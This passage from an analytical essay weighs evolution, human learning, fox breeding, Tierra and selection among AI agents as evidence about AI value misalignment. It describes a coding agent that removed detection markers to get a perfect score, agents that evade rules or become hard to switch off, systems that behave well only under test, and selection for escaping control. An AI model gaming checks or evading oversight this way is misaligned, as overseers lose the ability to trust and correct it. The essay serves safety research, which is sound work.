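Today's language models fit Byrnes's conditions better than he expected. People write the learning algorithm, but gradient descent determines how the model produces its answers, and the finished model mostly runs with its weights fixed. Byrnes allowed that the comparison with evolution might be sound for a system that starts with extensive knowledge from training and can extend it by itself. His forecast about engineering is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2021. His point about the genome is unaffected, because gradient descent changes the network that acts directly, without anything like a genome in between.

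### Why humans don't want fitness

Pope also considers human learning the better comparison, and his main argument uses an idea from probability theory. Someone who knows what is in an oven and how hot it is can predict how the cake will turn out, and gains nothing by learning who set the dial. The temperature and the ingredients screen off the person who set it. Let V be a person's values, L their innate learning process including its rewards, S their surroundings, and F the history of selection for fitness. Pope's claim is that

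P(V | L, S, F) = P(V | L, S).

Natural selection affected a person's values only by shaping L and the person's surroundings, so someone who fully knew both would learn nothing more about those values by studying evolution.

That seems correct, but it shows less than it appears to. The training process and data screen off an AI system's developers in the same way, yet what developers want still matters because they choose both. Developers can fail to get the values they want in two ways. The rewards they set up may not capture what they want, and the system may form values that don't match the rewards. Human learning is evidence only about the second gap, between rewards and values. Human evolution is evidence about both gaps together, from what selection favoured to what people want, although selection, unlike developers, shaped rewards without foresight.

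Pope next argues that the human mismatch arose because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. None could desire it more than their neighbours did, and selection can't increase a desire that no animal has. Hubinger and colleagues made the related point in 2019 that food and pain act directly on the senses, but nothing early humans saw could have revealed that DNA exists. A desire for fitness would therefore have required an innate model of how heredity works, which the genome would have had to specify with almost no help from experience.

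AI training lacks this cause of mismatch. Before developers reward a language model for being honest or helpful, it has already been trained on text that includes a great deal about honesty and help, so it has concepts of them that the rewards can strengthen. This is probably the best reason to think that the human case exaggerates the risk of a mismatch. But the text also covers flattery and people who work only for a high score, and developers may strengthen one of those concepts by mistake.

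People now learn about genetic fitness at school and still don't want it. This is weak evidence against Pope's argument, because most of them have formed their basic wants by then, and nobody rewards them for thinking about their genes.

Pope also objects to describing prehistory as training and modern life as the use of a finished product. A person born today learns from scratch in modern surroundings, so he compares ancestral and modern humans to two separate training runs on different data. This works for a taste for video games, which people acquire by growing up with them. It is less convincing for contraception, because many women who had grown up before the pill began taking it within a few years of its approval in 1960. Their wants needn't have changed, since the pill gave them a new way to act on wants they already had. An AI system could similarly encounter new options after its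 training or late in it.

### A designer who leaves

Byrnes himself thinks the comparison with evolution can be repaired. In a later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) imagines an intelligent designer, Ev, who wanted humans to have high genetic fitness. A hundred thousand years ago, she gave them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of sensible drives, tested the result in Africa, and left. When she returns in 2025, she finds people taking Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them and playing video games indoors to satisfy their urge to explore.

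In this version, unlike natural selection, Ev thought about every drive she installed, but her creatures still surprised her because their inventions kept changing their surroundings. AI developers share this problem, since a system that invents technology might surprise them in the same way. We can't tell from the story how bad that surprise would be. Byrnes remarks that there is no answer to whether Ev would be pleased or horrified by modern humans, because she is fictional and readers can give her any goal that fits.

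It also omits most of what developers can do to check and correct a system. Byrnes supports testing before release but doubts that it can give much confidence, because a system that keeps learning will have ideas and options that nobody tested. He thinks supervision during operation makes a bigger difference, if people can keep it up. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* combines his story with Pope's argument and attributes the danger to Ev's absence, that is, to learning that runs for a long time without close feedback. On this account, developers control one cause of the human outcome. How much a company will supervise its systems depends on cost and competition, and evolution provides no evidence about either.

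Natural selection's near-total lack of supervision is also the feature that would be hardest for a developer to reproduce by accident. A partial lack is much easier to reproduce, since a company may run more copies of a system than its staff can check. A forecaster could reasonably treat Ev's story as a warning about such a company but give it little weight as a prediction about one that checks closely and can undo its mistakes.

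### How much weight evolution deserves

Pope once estimated that, on the question of how values relate to what a process rewards, about 60 percent of his evidence came from human learning, 4 percent from human evolution, and 36 percent from everything else, including economics, politics, microbial ecology and machine-learning results. He said he hadn't considered the figures very deeply. He later added that he had shifted quite a lot of the weight towards machine-learning results after learning more about deep learning.

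These are weights on evidence, not probabilities that AI is dangerous. If a forecaster uses them to average the rates that the different sources suggest, raising the rate suggested by evolution from 0 to 100 percent would raise the final estimate by only 4 percentage points. The same change in the rate suggested by human learning would raise it by 60 points.

Under the two-level model, Pope's weights for human learning and evolution, which have a ratio of 60 to 4, mean that he must expect the rate for AI training to lie nearly four times as far from evolution's rate as from human learning's, measured in log-odds. The standard way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by one over its variance. With large samples, nearly all of that variance comes from the difference between the observed process and the one being predicted. Weights in a ratio of 15 to 1 therefore require variances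 in a ratio of 1 to 15, and the square root of 15 is about 3.9.

That is a strong opinion, though not unreasonable given how differently the genome and a network's weights affect behaviour. A forecaster who expected the distance to be only twice as large would weight the two sources 4 to 1. The comparison of mechanisms supports the direction of Pope's judgment but doesn't yield either number.

Human learning doesn't give a purely reassuring answer. Pope counts humans as imperfectly aligned with their own rewards. Most people would refuse to press a button that stimulated their reward circuits as strongly as possible but killed someone in their family, because they value their relatives and not the signal that helped to form that attachment. Byrnes makes a similar point about cocaine, which he has no wish to take. But he also observes that societies seem to drift over time towards things that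 satisfy innate drives more directly, such as ice cream and social media.

The refusal to press the button could be good news for a developer, because it suggests that a mind can hold on to something worth valuing instead of chasing its reward. But it also means that a developer could get the reward exactly right and still not produce the intended values. Pope expects the values that people learn to stay fairly stable as their abilities grow. He argues that someone who loves dogs would be very unlikely to abolish them after becoming immensely powerful, although he grants that many people would harm themselves by making reckless changes to their own minds.

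### Whether Pope's standard is too strict

In his 2023 essay, Pope mainly argued against the "sharp left turn", a prediction that an AI system's abilities will at some point jump across many fields at once and that the methods that had kept it safe will stop working. People who make this prediction often cite how quickly humans went from stone tools to moon landings. Pope answered that if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and AI development lacks it, we have no reason to mention evolution in forecasts of AI progress.

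He illustrates this with a car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Investigators find that insane space clowns run the company and have fitted landmines in place of hubcaps. He says other carmakers can learn practically nothing from these explosions, because their cars don't share the cause.

One critic replied that the same standard would rule out nearly every reference class, since the mechanism in a past case rarely carries over unchanged. The critic also thought that if the clowns had dominated the car market, their hubcaps would be a valuable warning about how much to trust carmakers. Finally, the critic argued that if humans had turned out to pursue genetic fitness deliberately, everyone would have taken that as good news about AI, so the opposite finding must be at least slightly bad news.

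Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent probability to the hypothesis that optimisation of any kind strongly tends to produce minds with the wrong wants. If the hypothesis is true, a mismatch in humans was almost certain. Pope thinks it was also almost certain if the hypothesis is false, because it follows from the two levels of evolution, which AI training lacks. If Pope is right, then by Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, the mismatch in humans should leave the forecaster's probability close to 50 percent.

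| Chance of a human mismatch if G is false | Probability of G after observing humans |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |

The critic is right that any figure below 100 percent makes the human mismatch some evidence for G. But the evidence is slight if Pope is nearly right. With a figure of 90 percent, the forecaster had only a 5 percent chance of finding that humans pursued fitness, which would have refuted G. The mismatch was far more likely, and it raises the probability of G by less than three points. The disagreement is therefore about how surprising the mismatch would have been without a general tendency. The argument about the missing concept suggests that it would hardly have been surprising.

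Rejecting this reference class doesn't require rejecting others. A class can be useful without having an identical mechanism if it shares enough of the relevant causes that the rest differ only modestly. The observational patients in the Alport trial were useful because they had the same disease as the randomised patients.

### The dispute about culture

Pope's if-then argument assumes that we understand the human jump. He attributes the jump to culture, which saved some of the learning that had previously been lost at each death. At a conservative two updates per second, a single brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, human knowledge advances roughly 100,000 times faster than the genome. Once human ancestors could pass on enough of what they learned, progress sped up dramatically.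 AI developers can't get a comparable gain by saving wasted learning, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model.

Another critic, writing later in 2023, found this explanation somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals already pass on information in many ways besides genes, including imitation and chemical signals. About a tenth of the neurons in certain areas of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same, which looks like a substantial channel for copying behaviour. If passing on learning was so valuable and animals already had the means to do it, it is odd that they went so long without taking advantage of it.

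The critic proposes instead that culture was a new kind of evolving thing, and that its evolution produced the use of fire, language and trade. On this account, the jump came when human groups acquired particular ideas that could spread and build on one another, not simply when more information could pass between generations. Today's differences between humans and chimpanzees wouldn't show which account is true. Chihuahuas are more docile than wolves, but that doesn't show that their ancestors separated from other wolves because they were unusually docile.

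A reader defended Pope by saying that these other channels are far weaker than speech. A beaver's dam helps its young without teaching them to build a better one, and copying an action doesn't convey why it works. This seems fair about the amount of information, but it doesn't show that the amount caused the jump. Nobody knows whether it did, so the first condition of Pope's argument is unmet, and human history remains some evidence about how abruptly abilities can grow.

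The objection weakens his argument about values much less. Whichever account of culture is correct, early humans lacked a concept of fitness, and a small genome had to build a large brain. Culture matters in a different way, because it changed both people's options and what they admired. Monasteries that value celibacy, for example, spread through teaching even though their members have no children. Whether AI systems that exchange ideas could form values this way is best considered alongside competition among them.

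### A general argument that needs no species

Some pessimists can reach the same conclusion without using evolution as evidence. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that training corrects beliefs more reliably than it corrects values. A mind with a false belief makes predictions that fail, and training reduces the error. If a mind's values match the developers' wishes in every case they test but not in others, the mismatch causes no failed predictions, so training has no error to correct. He expected this of both natural selection and gradient descent.

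Byrnes accepts evolution as an example of a claim that is true of learning algorithms in general, but he thinks the comparison is unhelpful for predicting how one particular algorithm will behave. This distinction seems right. Yudkowsky's premise concerns what a training signal can detect. Researchers can test it on neural networks without knowing anything about human evolution, and if it fails those tests, the example of humans won't be a reason to keep it.

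The opposing general argument doesn't use species either. In his review, Byrnes describes the argument that people can usually say what they want to happen long before anyone knows how to bring it about. For example, someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still oppose making one. If developers can give an AI system such preferences, the preferences may cover actions the system learns to perform only later. Pessimists doubt that the preferences would remain intact while the system's ideas and options changed so much, and facts about human evolution in the Pleistocene can't settle that disagreement.

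### Does human learning pass the same test?

If evolution is a poor guide because it lacks the relevant causes, human learning must also be judged by whether it has them. Human learning and AI training both shape behaviour directly, and both people and AI systems absorb human culture. Human learning is also easier to study than evolution, because people learn every day and scientists can run experiments on them, whereas most of the selection pressures on early humans are unknown.

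Innate rewards are the stage most likely to differ. Byrnes thinks people's most cherished values ultimately come from evolved social instincts. A child who grows up kind has usually had kind parents, but also has a brain that finds company pleasant and another person's distress unpleasant. A language model has no such instincts unless training on human writing or on people's judgments creates something that serves the same function. If upbringing succeeds because of these instincts, the model could resemble a child at every other stage and still turn out differently, just as mice matched rats and humans in the first stage of breaking down aflatoxins but not in the second.

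Differences in timing and power may also matter. Children keep learning into adulthood among people roughly as capable as themselves, who can punish or exclude them. A trained model may work for months with fixed weights, and a superhuman one would be more capable than the people supervising it. Most evidence about human values comes from people who needed others' cooperation, so it is a much less reliable guide to what someone would do without that need.

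Pope acknowledges that human learning covers only a tiny part of the possible ways to form a mind, but he argues that human evolution covers an even smaller part. Studying billions of people doesn't remove this limit, just as counting more species doesn't reduce τ, the spread between kinds of process. Because all people share one basic brain design, they can show how strongly upbringing affects human values, but not what the same upbringing would do to a learner without human drives. The nearest available examples of such learners are the AI systems themselves.

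## Selective breeding, digital evolution and selection among AI systems

Gradient descent shapes one model at a time, but finished models then go through a selection process. Companies release them, customers adopt some and ignore others, and developers build the next versions from the ones that did well. If this process is natural selection, AI systems and animals have a cause in common that comparing genomes with weights leaves out, and this makes species a closer reference class for AI systems.

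### Three conditions that AI systems meet

As Hendrycks argued in 2023, AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, differences in fitness, and heredity. Fitness here means how widely people copy and run a system. A new system can inherit traits when developers copy a whole model, reuse the data or code of earlier versions, or imitate their competitors. The conditions don't require DNA or even life, and Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology.

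Meeting the conditions doesn't determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks expects selfish ones to. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. This can happen even if nobody wants a selfish agent. Suppose a company runs two AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It tells one never to break the law and the other not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and a few things more, so it will tend to earn more, and the company will copy it. Similarly, an agent that has been built into a company's daily work is harder to switch off than one that isn't, so after a few years more of the first kind will be running.

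Animals sometimes help one another, mostly when they are related or can expect a favour in return. Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity would protect people from AI systems, because an AI system is not related to people and one that surpassed them at everything would gain little from their favours. He also expects selection to change AI quickly, because change depends on the number of generations, and software can go through many in a year.

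The neuroscientist Zador and the computer scientist LeCun saw no such pressure when they wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* for Scientific American in 2019. They argued that intelligence is a means to goals and does not supply any, and that AI systems never went through the selection that gave animals a survival instinct. They supported this by comparing male and female Asian elephants. The females live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because the strongest get to mate. This is better evidence than most comparisons between species, since male and female elephants presumably don't differ much in intelligence.

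But Zador and LeCun's argument is about where AI systems came from, and Hendrycks's is about what happens to them after people build them. Both could be right, because the first agents could have no interest in surviving and their distant descendants could still act as if they had one.

### How Darwinian the process is

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but reject Hendrycks's conclusion that selection among these systems produces selfishness. Poodles, which are selectively bred, meet the conditions as fully as wolves do. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in a minimal sense when he argues that AI systems undergo it, but in the narrower sense of blind, unguided selection when he argues that it produces selfishness.

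Boudry and Friederich separate the two senses using a framework that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith published in 2009. He treats populations as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, including how accurately their members copy themselves and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Boudry and Friederich add some further dimensions. Current AI compares roughly as follows.

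| Dimension | Typical wild animals | AI systems today |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Very accurate, with rare small errors | Exact, unless somebody changes the copy |
| New variants | Random mutation and mixing of parents' genes | Mostly deliberate changes, some of them large |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rival companies |
| Reasons for success | Mostly the animal's own traits | The system's traits, but also price and marketing |
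| Who chooses what reproduces | Nobody | Developers and customers |

The row on inheritance matters because natural selection builds complex adaptations by accumulating small changes within a lineage. This accumulation works less well when companies borrow freely from one another, because borrowing mixes the lineages. Human culture also spreads through borrowing, so AI systems that passed instructions to one another might change as cultures do, without any change to their weights.

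Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the last row. People control which individuals reproduce under domesticated selection, but not under feral selection. House cats are in between, because most choose their own mates. The outcome of domesticated selection depends on what the breeders want and how well they can select for it, so "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Some people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

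The class of everything that meets Lewontin's conditions is therefore not homogeneous in Salmon's sense, because how often its members are selfish towards people depends on who controls their reproduction. A rate that comes mostly from wild animals is a poor guide to systems that people choose to copy.

A less Darwinian process isn't necessarily safer, though. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares Darwinian evolution with Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit improvements their parents acquired during life, and agent-directed evolution, in which intelligent agents plan the changes. It warns that more capable AI systems may arrive faster at whatever behaviour a mistaken evaluation favours, without correcting the mistake. Boudry and Friederich don't expect blind selection, because they think a self-improving AI system would direct its own development with foresight.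 They seem right, but the system would use that foresight to meet whatever criteria it already has. Foresight therefore removes one source of selfishness but makes errors in the criteria more serious.

Competition between companies might also produce dangerous systems that no company wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made flying safer. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, regulators investigate accidents, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. They acknowledge that AI has far more uses than aircraft and that engineers understand it less well. The example also depends on customers being able to see a failure and link it to a company. Customers may never notice that an AI adviser is subtly biased towards keeping their business.

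### What breeders have achieved

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known experiment on breeding for docility, selecting silver foxes for tameness. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment in Siberia for decades, described it in *American Scientist* in 1999.

The team began with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food while trying to stroke and handle it, and repeated this every month until the pup was six or seven months old. The team then sorted the foxes into classes. Foxes that fled or bit went into the lowest class, and those that tolerated handling but showed no friendliness went into the next. By the sixth generation, the team needed a new top class for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. No more than about 5 percent of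 males and 20 percent of females became parents. The foxes received no training and spent little time with people, so that their tameness would reflect their genes more than their experience.

| Generation | Pups in the top class |
|---|---|
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| About the 30th to 35th | 70–80% |

A standard formula from animal breeding helps to explain the speed:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential.

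The expected change in a trait over one generation is its heritability multiplied by the selection differential. Heritability is the share of the variation in the trait that offspring reliably inherit, and the selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average. Trut estimated that genes account for about 35 percent of the variation in how defensively foxes respond to people. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5 percent of males average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean and the tamest 20 percent of females about 1.4, so the parents average about 1.7. Their pups should then be 0.35 × 1.7, or about 0.6, standard deviations tamer than the previous generation. Natural selection on a trait is seldom this strong for so long.

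The criterion also determined the direction. The team later bred another line of foxes for aggression towards people, and those became fiercer.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Kathryn Lord and colleagues, 2019) challenged the popular account that selecting wild foxes for tameness alone in Belyaev's experiment also gave them spotted coats, floppy ears and curly tails. Lord and colleagues traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms in eastern Canada, where farmers had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Some of those farm foxes were already tame, and some of the supposed side effects had appeared before Belyaev began. This weakens the claim that tameness brings a whole set of other traits with it. The share of tame pups still rose during the experiment, but because the foxes came from farmed stock, the experiment can't show how quickly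 anyone could tame a truly wild fox.

Domestic animals are a favourable sample because they include only the species that people succeeded in domesticating. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large wild plant-eating mammals that were candidates for domestication, of which only 14 were domesticated. That 9 percent is not a success rate for breeding, since people never seriously tried with many of these species, and others were unsuitable because of their diet or slow growth. But bad temper was also an obstacle, as with zebras. An optimist who looks only at sheep and dogs overlooks such failures, much as a biologist who studies only living lineages overlooks the reckless ones that died out.

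Another difference is that fox breeders could test more directly for the behaviour they wanted than AI developers can. The handler's test closely resembled the situation in which people wanted foxes to be tame, and the foxes did not know they were being tested. AI developers want to know what a system would do with powers they have not yet given it, and a sufficiently capable system might recognise the test. The fox experiment shows that selecting on observed behaviour can change that behaviour a great deal, but it is weaker evidence about behaviour in situations that no breeder has observed.

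In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers breeding a better analogy for machine training than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks it quite plausible that humans would be friendly and accept correction across the range of behaviour they now show if somebody had been breeding them for those traits. He thinks the breeding programme might break down only at abilities far beyond those of people today if the cleverest of the friendly humans kept running it carefully.

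Christiano's breeding programme combines general intelligence with deliberate selection for friendliness. Human evolution produced general intelligence without anyone selecting for friendliness, and the fox breeders selected for friendliness in an animal that couldn't understand what they were doing. Because Christiano's case is imaginary, it adds no observed frequency to the evidence. A pessimist could imagine the same programme and expect some of its subjects to learn what the breeders wanted to see. The example is most useful for showing how little we can infer from human evolution about a process with a careful selector.

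### Evolution inside a computer

Researchers have also run evolution on computers without a breeder. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs competed for memory and processing time. He started it with one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Tierra occasionally changed a bit at random, and when memory filled up, it deleted programs, mostly the oldest ones and those that made errors. Ray didn't score the programs on any task, so the ones that spread were the ones that left more copies.

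Parasites soon appeared. A Tierran program located the parts of its own code by searching for short marker patterns, and it measured its length between the markers at its start and end. In one program, a mutation made a marker in the middle match the one at the end. The program measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those 45 to its offspring, which therefore lacked the copying routine. The offspring could still reproduce by using a neighbour's copying routine, because a program that couldn't find a marker in its own code searched neighbouring memory, and Tierra allowed programs to run one another's code, though not to overwrite it. Because the offspring were so short, they multiplied quickly.

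The parasites couldn't multiply without hosts, so they became rarer whenever they crowded the hosts out. Hosts that resisted the parasites then spread. They were followed by "hyper-parasites", which let a parasite start using their code and then took over its processing time to copy themselves.

Tierra shows that parasitism and exploitation can evolve without biological organisms. It can't show how often such selection produces minds with selfish values, because a program of 45 instructions has no mind. Nor does it provide a second kind of value-forming process for estimating τ, since it is natural selection in a different medium. Ray set no goal, but his rules let programs run one another's code, and this kind of parasite could not have arisen otherwise.

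The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, is less Darwinian in design than its name suggests. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, and has a language model rewrite that agent's code. It tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it works. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent.

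Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, described the system in April 2026 as a step towards uncontrolled evolution. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answered that its designers chose the tests that largely determine which agents reproduce, and that no agent reproduces outside the experiment. He seems right to place the system much nearer to corn breeding than to Tierra. But its agents, like corn, can meet a breeder's criterion without having the quality the breeder wanted. Zhang and colleagues reported that when they selected for agents that didn't falsely claim to have used a tool, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect such claims.

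### The exchange over evolvable AI

In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. These scenarios correspond closely to domesticated and feral selection. They argue that evolvability may be a more important threshold than human-level intelligence, since viruses are dangerous without being intelligent. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they add that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of relying on lucky mutations.

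Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS, which appeared in July 2026 with a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thought they had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered partly with the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious harm. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objected that precautions can also do harm. For example, some countries suspended a Covid vaccine for fear of blood clots, although Covid itself caused far more of them. This dispute is about how to act under uncertainty. A threat with a probability of 2 percent can justify precautions, but the need for precautions doesn't make the threat more probable.

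They also disagree about whether deceptive output from current models shows that the models have goals, a question that depends on evidence from the models themselves. Three other disagreements are about how selection works.

#### Many selectors

Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. Müller and his co-authors argue that AI development looks more like an ecology than like animal husbandry, because so many users, hobbyists and competitors decide what to copy. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may select for holding people's attention, and a criminal may select for getting past filters.

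Boudry replies that domestication has usually involved many breeders. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central plan, often without realising it. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, as dog breeds illustrate, which should make it less likely that all AI systems end up selfish.

A weak preference that all users share can affect selection more than strong preferences that differ, because differing preferences tend to cancel out. Suppose a thousand groups of users each push some trait one unit in a random direction. The average push will typically be about 1/√1000, or 0.03 units. If each group also pushes 0.1 units towards agents that are hard to give up, that part of the average stays at 0.1, about three times as large as the average of the random pushes.

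The historical comparison is also less comforting than it first seems. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders work towards a goal, from unconscious selection, in which they change a population without meaning to. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, he considered unconscious selection fundamental to the history of domestication, because natural selection inevitably continues in environments that people have made. For instance, although farmers controlled their fields, some weeds came to resemble crops because farmers pulled up the ones they could recognise and left the ones they couldn't.

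Boudry is right that selection by many humans is not blind, but that doesn't rule out traits that none of them wanted. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues produced such a trait in an experiment published in October 2026, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave arithmetic problems to populations of twenty agents. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a copy of a successful agent replaced it, and the language model rewrote the copy's prompt at random.

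In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers had no penalty, but each token (a short piece of text) that the agent wrote cost one unit. At first, the average agent there used 309 tokens per problem, so it lost about 209 units a round and at that rate would have gone bankrupt in the fifth. A third population lost two randomly chosen agents each round, which showed the effect of the rewriting alone.

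| Population | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per problem, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fined for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charged for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The agents that paid for tokens became much worse at arithmetic, although the market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy. Their prompts had come to include orders such as "Silence is mandatory". Random rewriting can't explain the decline, because accuracy if anything rose where agents were removed at random. The agents didn't plan the decline either, since they had no memory, received no feedback, and never learned how the market paid them.

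This is the best direct evidence here that competition among AI agents can produce bad traits that nobody chose, but it falls far short of establishing Hendrycks's conclusion. The researchers set the rules and controlled all reproduction, so this was domesticated selection, and the resulting agents were careless rather than power-seeking. Only the prompts evolved, while the model's weights stayed the same. A real customer would also presumably notice that nine in ten sums were wrong, though Pilgrim and colleagues expect the risk to be greater where people can't or don't check the work.

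#### Selection for intelligence

Farmers have bred animals for milk, wool and meat, none of which makes an animal much harder to control. Boudry quotes Müller et al.'s objection that people will select AI for cognitive capacity, which is what has kept humans in control of animals. He replies that chess programs have improved for decades and now play far better than any human, without becoming harder to control.

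We can make the disagreement more precise with the theory of correlated traits, which Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold applied to selection in 1983. If breeders select on trait A alone, then

change in trait B = strength of selection on A × heritable covariance of A and B.

The covariance is positive if individuals with more of A tend to pass on more of B, and negative if they tend to pass on less. In the token market, token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.81, so selecting for lower token use also reduced accuracy. If A is general capability and B is willingness to accept human control, selecting for capability does not change willingness when the covariance is zero. When it is negative, selecting for capability reduces willingness, even though no developer wants that, unless developers also select for willingness strongly enough to compensate.

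Chess programs suggest a covariance near zero, but only for skill at chess. A better chess program has no more information about its programmers than a weaker one and can only make moves on the board, whereas a more capable general agent may have a great deal of information about the people who supervise it and can act in the same world as they do. We therefore can't get the covariance for such agents from chess programs or from counts of species.

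Greater capability could also weaken control without affecting willingness. Boudry argues mainly that intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate, and Zador and LeCun's example of elephants supports his argument. His opponents also make a different but compatible point, that control becomes harder as the gap in ability closes. A very capable system with slightly mistaken instructions could be hard to stop even if it had no interest in power.

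Müller and colleagues add that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry answers in his later essay that dog breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing about genes. However, a dog breeder can tolerate rare failures much more easily, because one dog in three thousand that bites does only local harm. The same failure rate would be unacceptable in an AI system if each failure could be a disaster, and it is hard to rule out by testing. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Ten thousand successful tests are therefore compatible with three failures in every ten thousand tasks, or 300 a day for a system that performs a million tasks daily.

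#### Selection for escape

Antibiotics kill most bacteria but leave the most resistant ones to multiply. Müller and his co-authors expect that any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI will likewise favour systems that can get around it.

This effect can be very fast. Suppose one self-copying program in 10,000 is good at hiding. A clean-up destroys 99 percent of the ordinary programs and half of those that are good at hiding, and the survivors then multiply until they fill the available computers again. Each clean-up raises the odds that a program is good at hiding by a factor of 50. After three clean-ups, about 93 percent of the programs are good at hiding, even if no program has changed.

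Boudry concedes the point for feral systems and thinks they would probably be very hard to eradicate. He denies that this would be the end of the world, arguing that hackers and antivirus companies have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and that people would have well-behaved AI systems to help them hunt the feral ones.

The antivirus record spans decades, but it is weak evidence about programs that would get cleverer over the generations. Boudry and Friederich themselves list most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because these viruses copy themselves without a source of variation. People write them, and although some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, they don't get cleverer from one generation to the next.

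Parasites depend on their hosts, so selection often favors those that leave some hosts alive. The chytrid fungus is an exception. It has probably wiped out dozens of amphibian species, partly because it can infect many species and so doesn't depend on any one of them. A feral AI system would depend on people for as long as people ran the power stations and repaired the computers. If machines took over that work, the comparison with parasites would be much weaker. Boudry notes another exception, the large animals that human hunters exterminated, but replies that mammoths had no domesticated allies as clever as the hunters. That reply is fair if people's domesticated AI systems are reliable allies.

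Domesticated selection can also favour evasion when control is imperfect, because models that behave well only during safety tests will still pass them. Boudry and Friederich find this argument nearly circular, because a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. They add that natural selection could be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it. They are right about the build-up, but selection for evasion can start from a few undetected cases, and a system could hide any unwanted goal, not just a selfish one. The developers' main advantage over people fighting feral programs is that as soon as they find a problem, they can stop copying that line and return to an earlier version. This helps more the sooner they find the problem.

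### What everyone agrees would be dangerous

Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich, and the PNAS paper all agree that the result would be dangerous to people if AI systems reproduced without human control, varied, passed on their traits and competed for resources over many generations. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents for this reason. The sources disagree about how likely these conditions are to arise and how much damage would follow.

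We can separate the parts of the question with a standard rule of probability. Let S be the outcome that advanced AI systems acquire selfish values, and F the condition that they come under feral selection. Then

P(S) = P(F) × P(S | F) + P(not F) × P(S | not F).

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of S is 80 percent under feral selection and 10 percent otherwise. If the chance of feral selection is 5 percent, the overall chance of S is about 14 percent, and if it is 50 percent, the overall chance is 45 percent. Wild species are relevant mainly to P(S | F), and breeding is relevant to P(S | not F). Neither shows how likely people are to lose control of copying, although the overall chance of S depends heavily on it.

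Even P(S | F) wouldn't simply equal the rate among wild animals. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs are not wolves. They descend from animals that people bred, and they keep many of the traits people chose, including friendliness to strangers. Feral AI systems would likewise start with the traits their developers had selected, and might keep some of them. How long those traits lasted would depend on whether docility was a disadvantage and on how many generations passed, and software could go through as many generations in weeks as dogs do in centuries.

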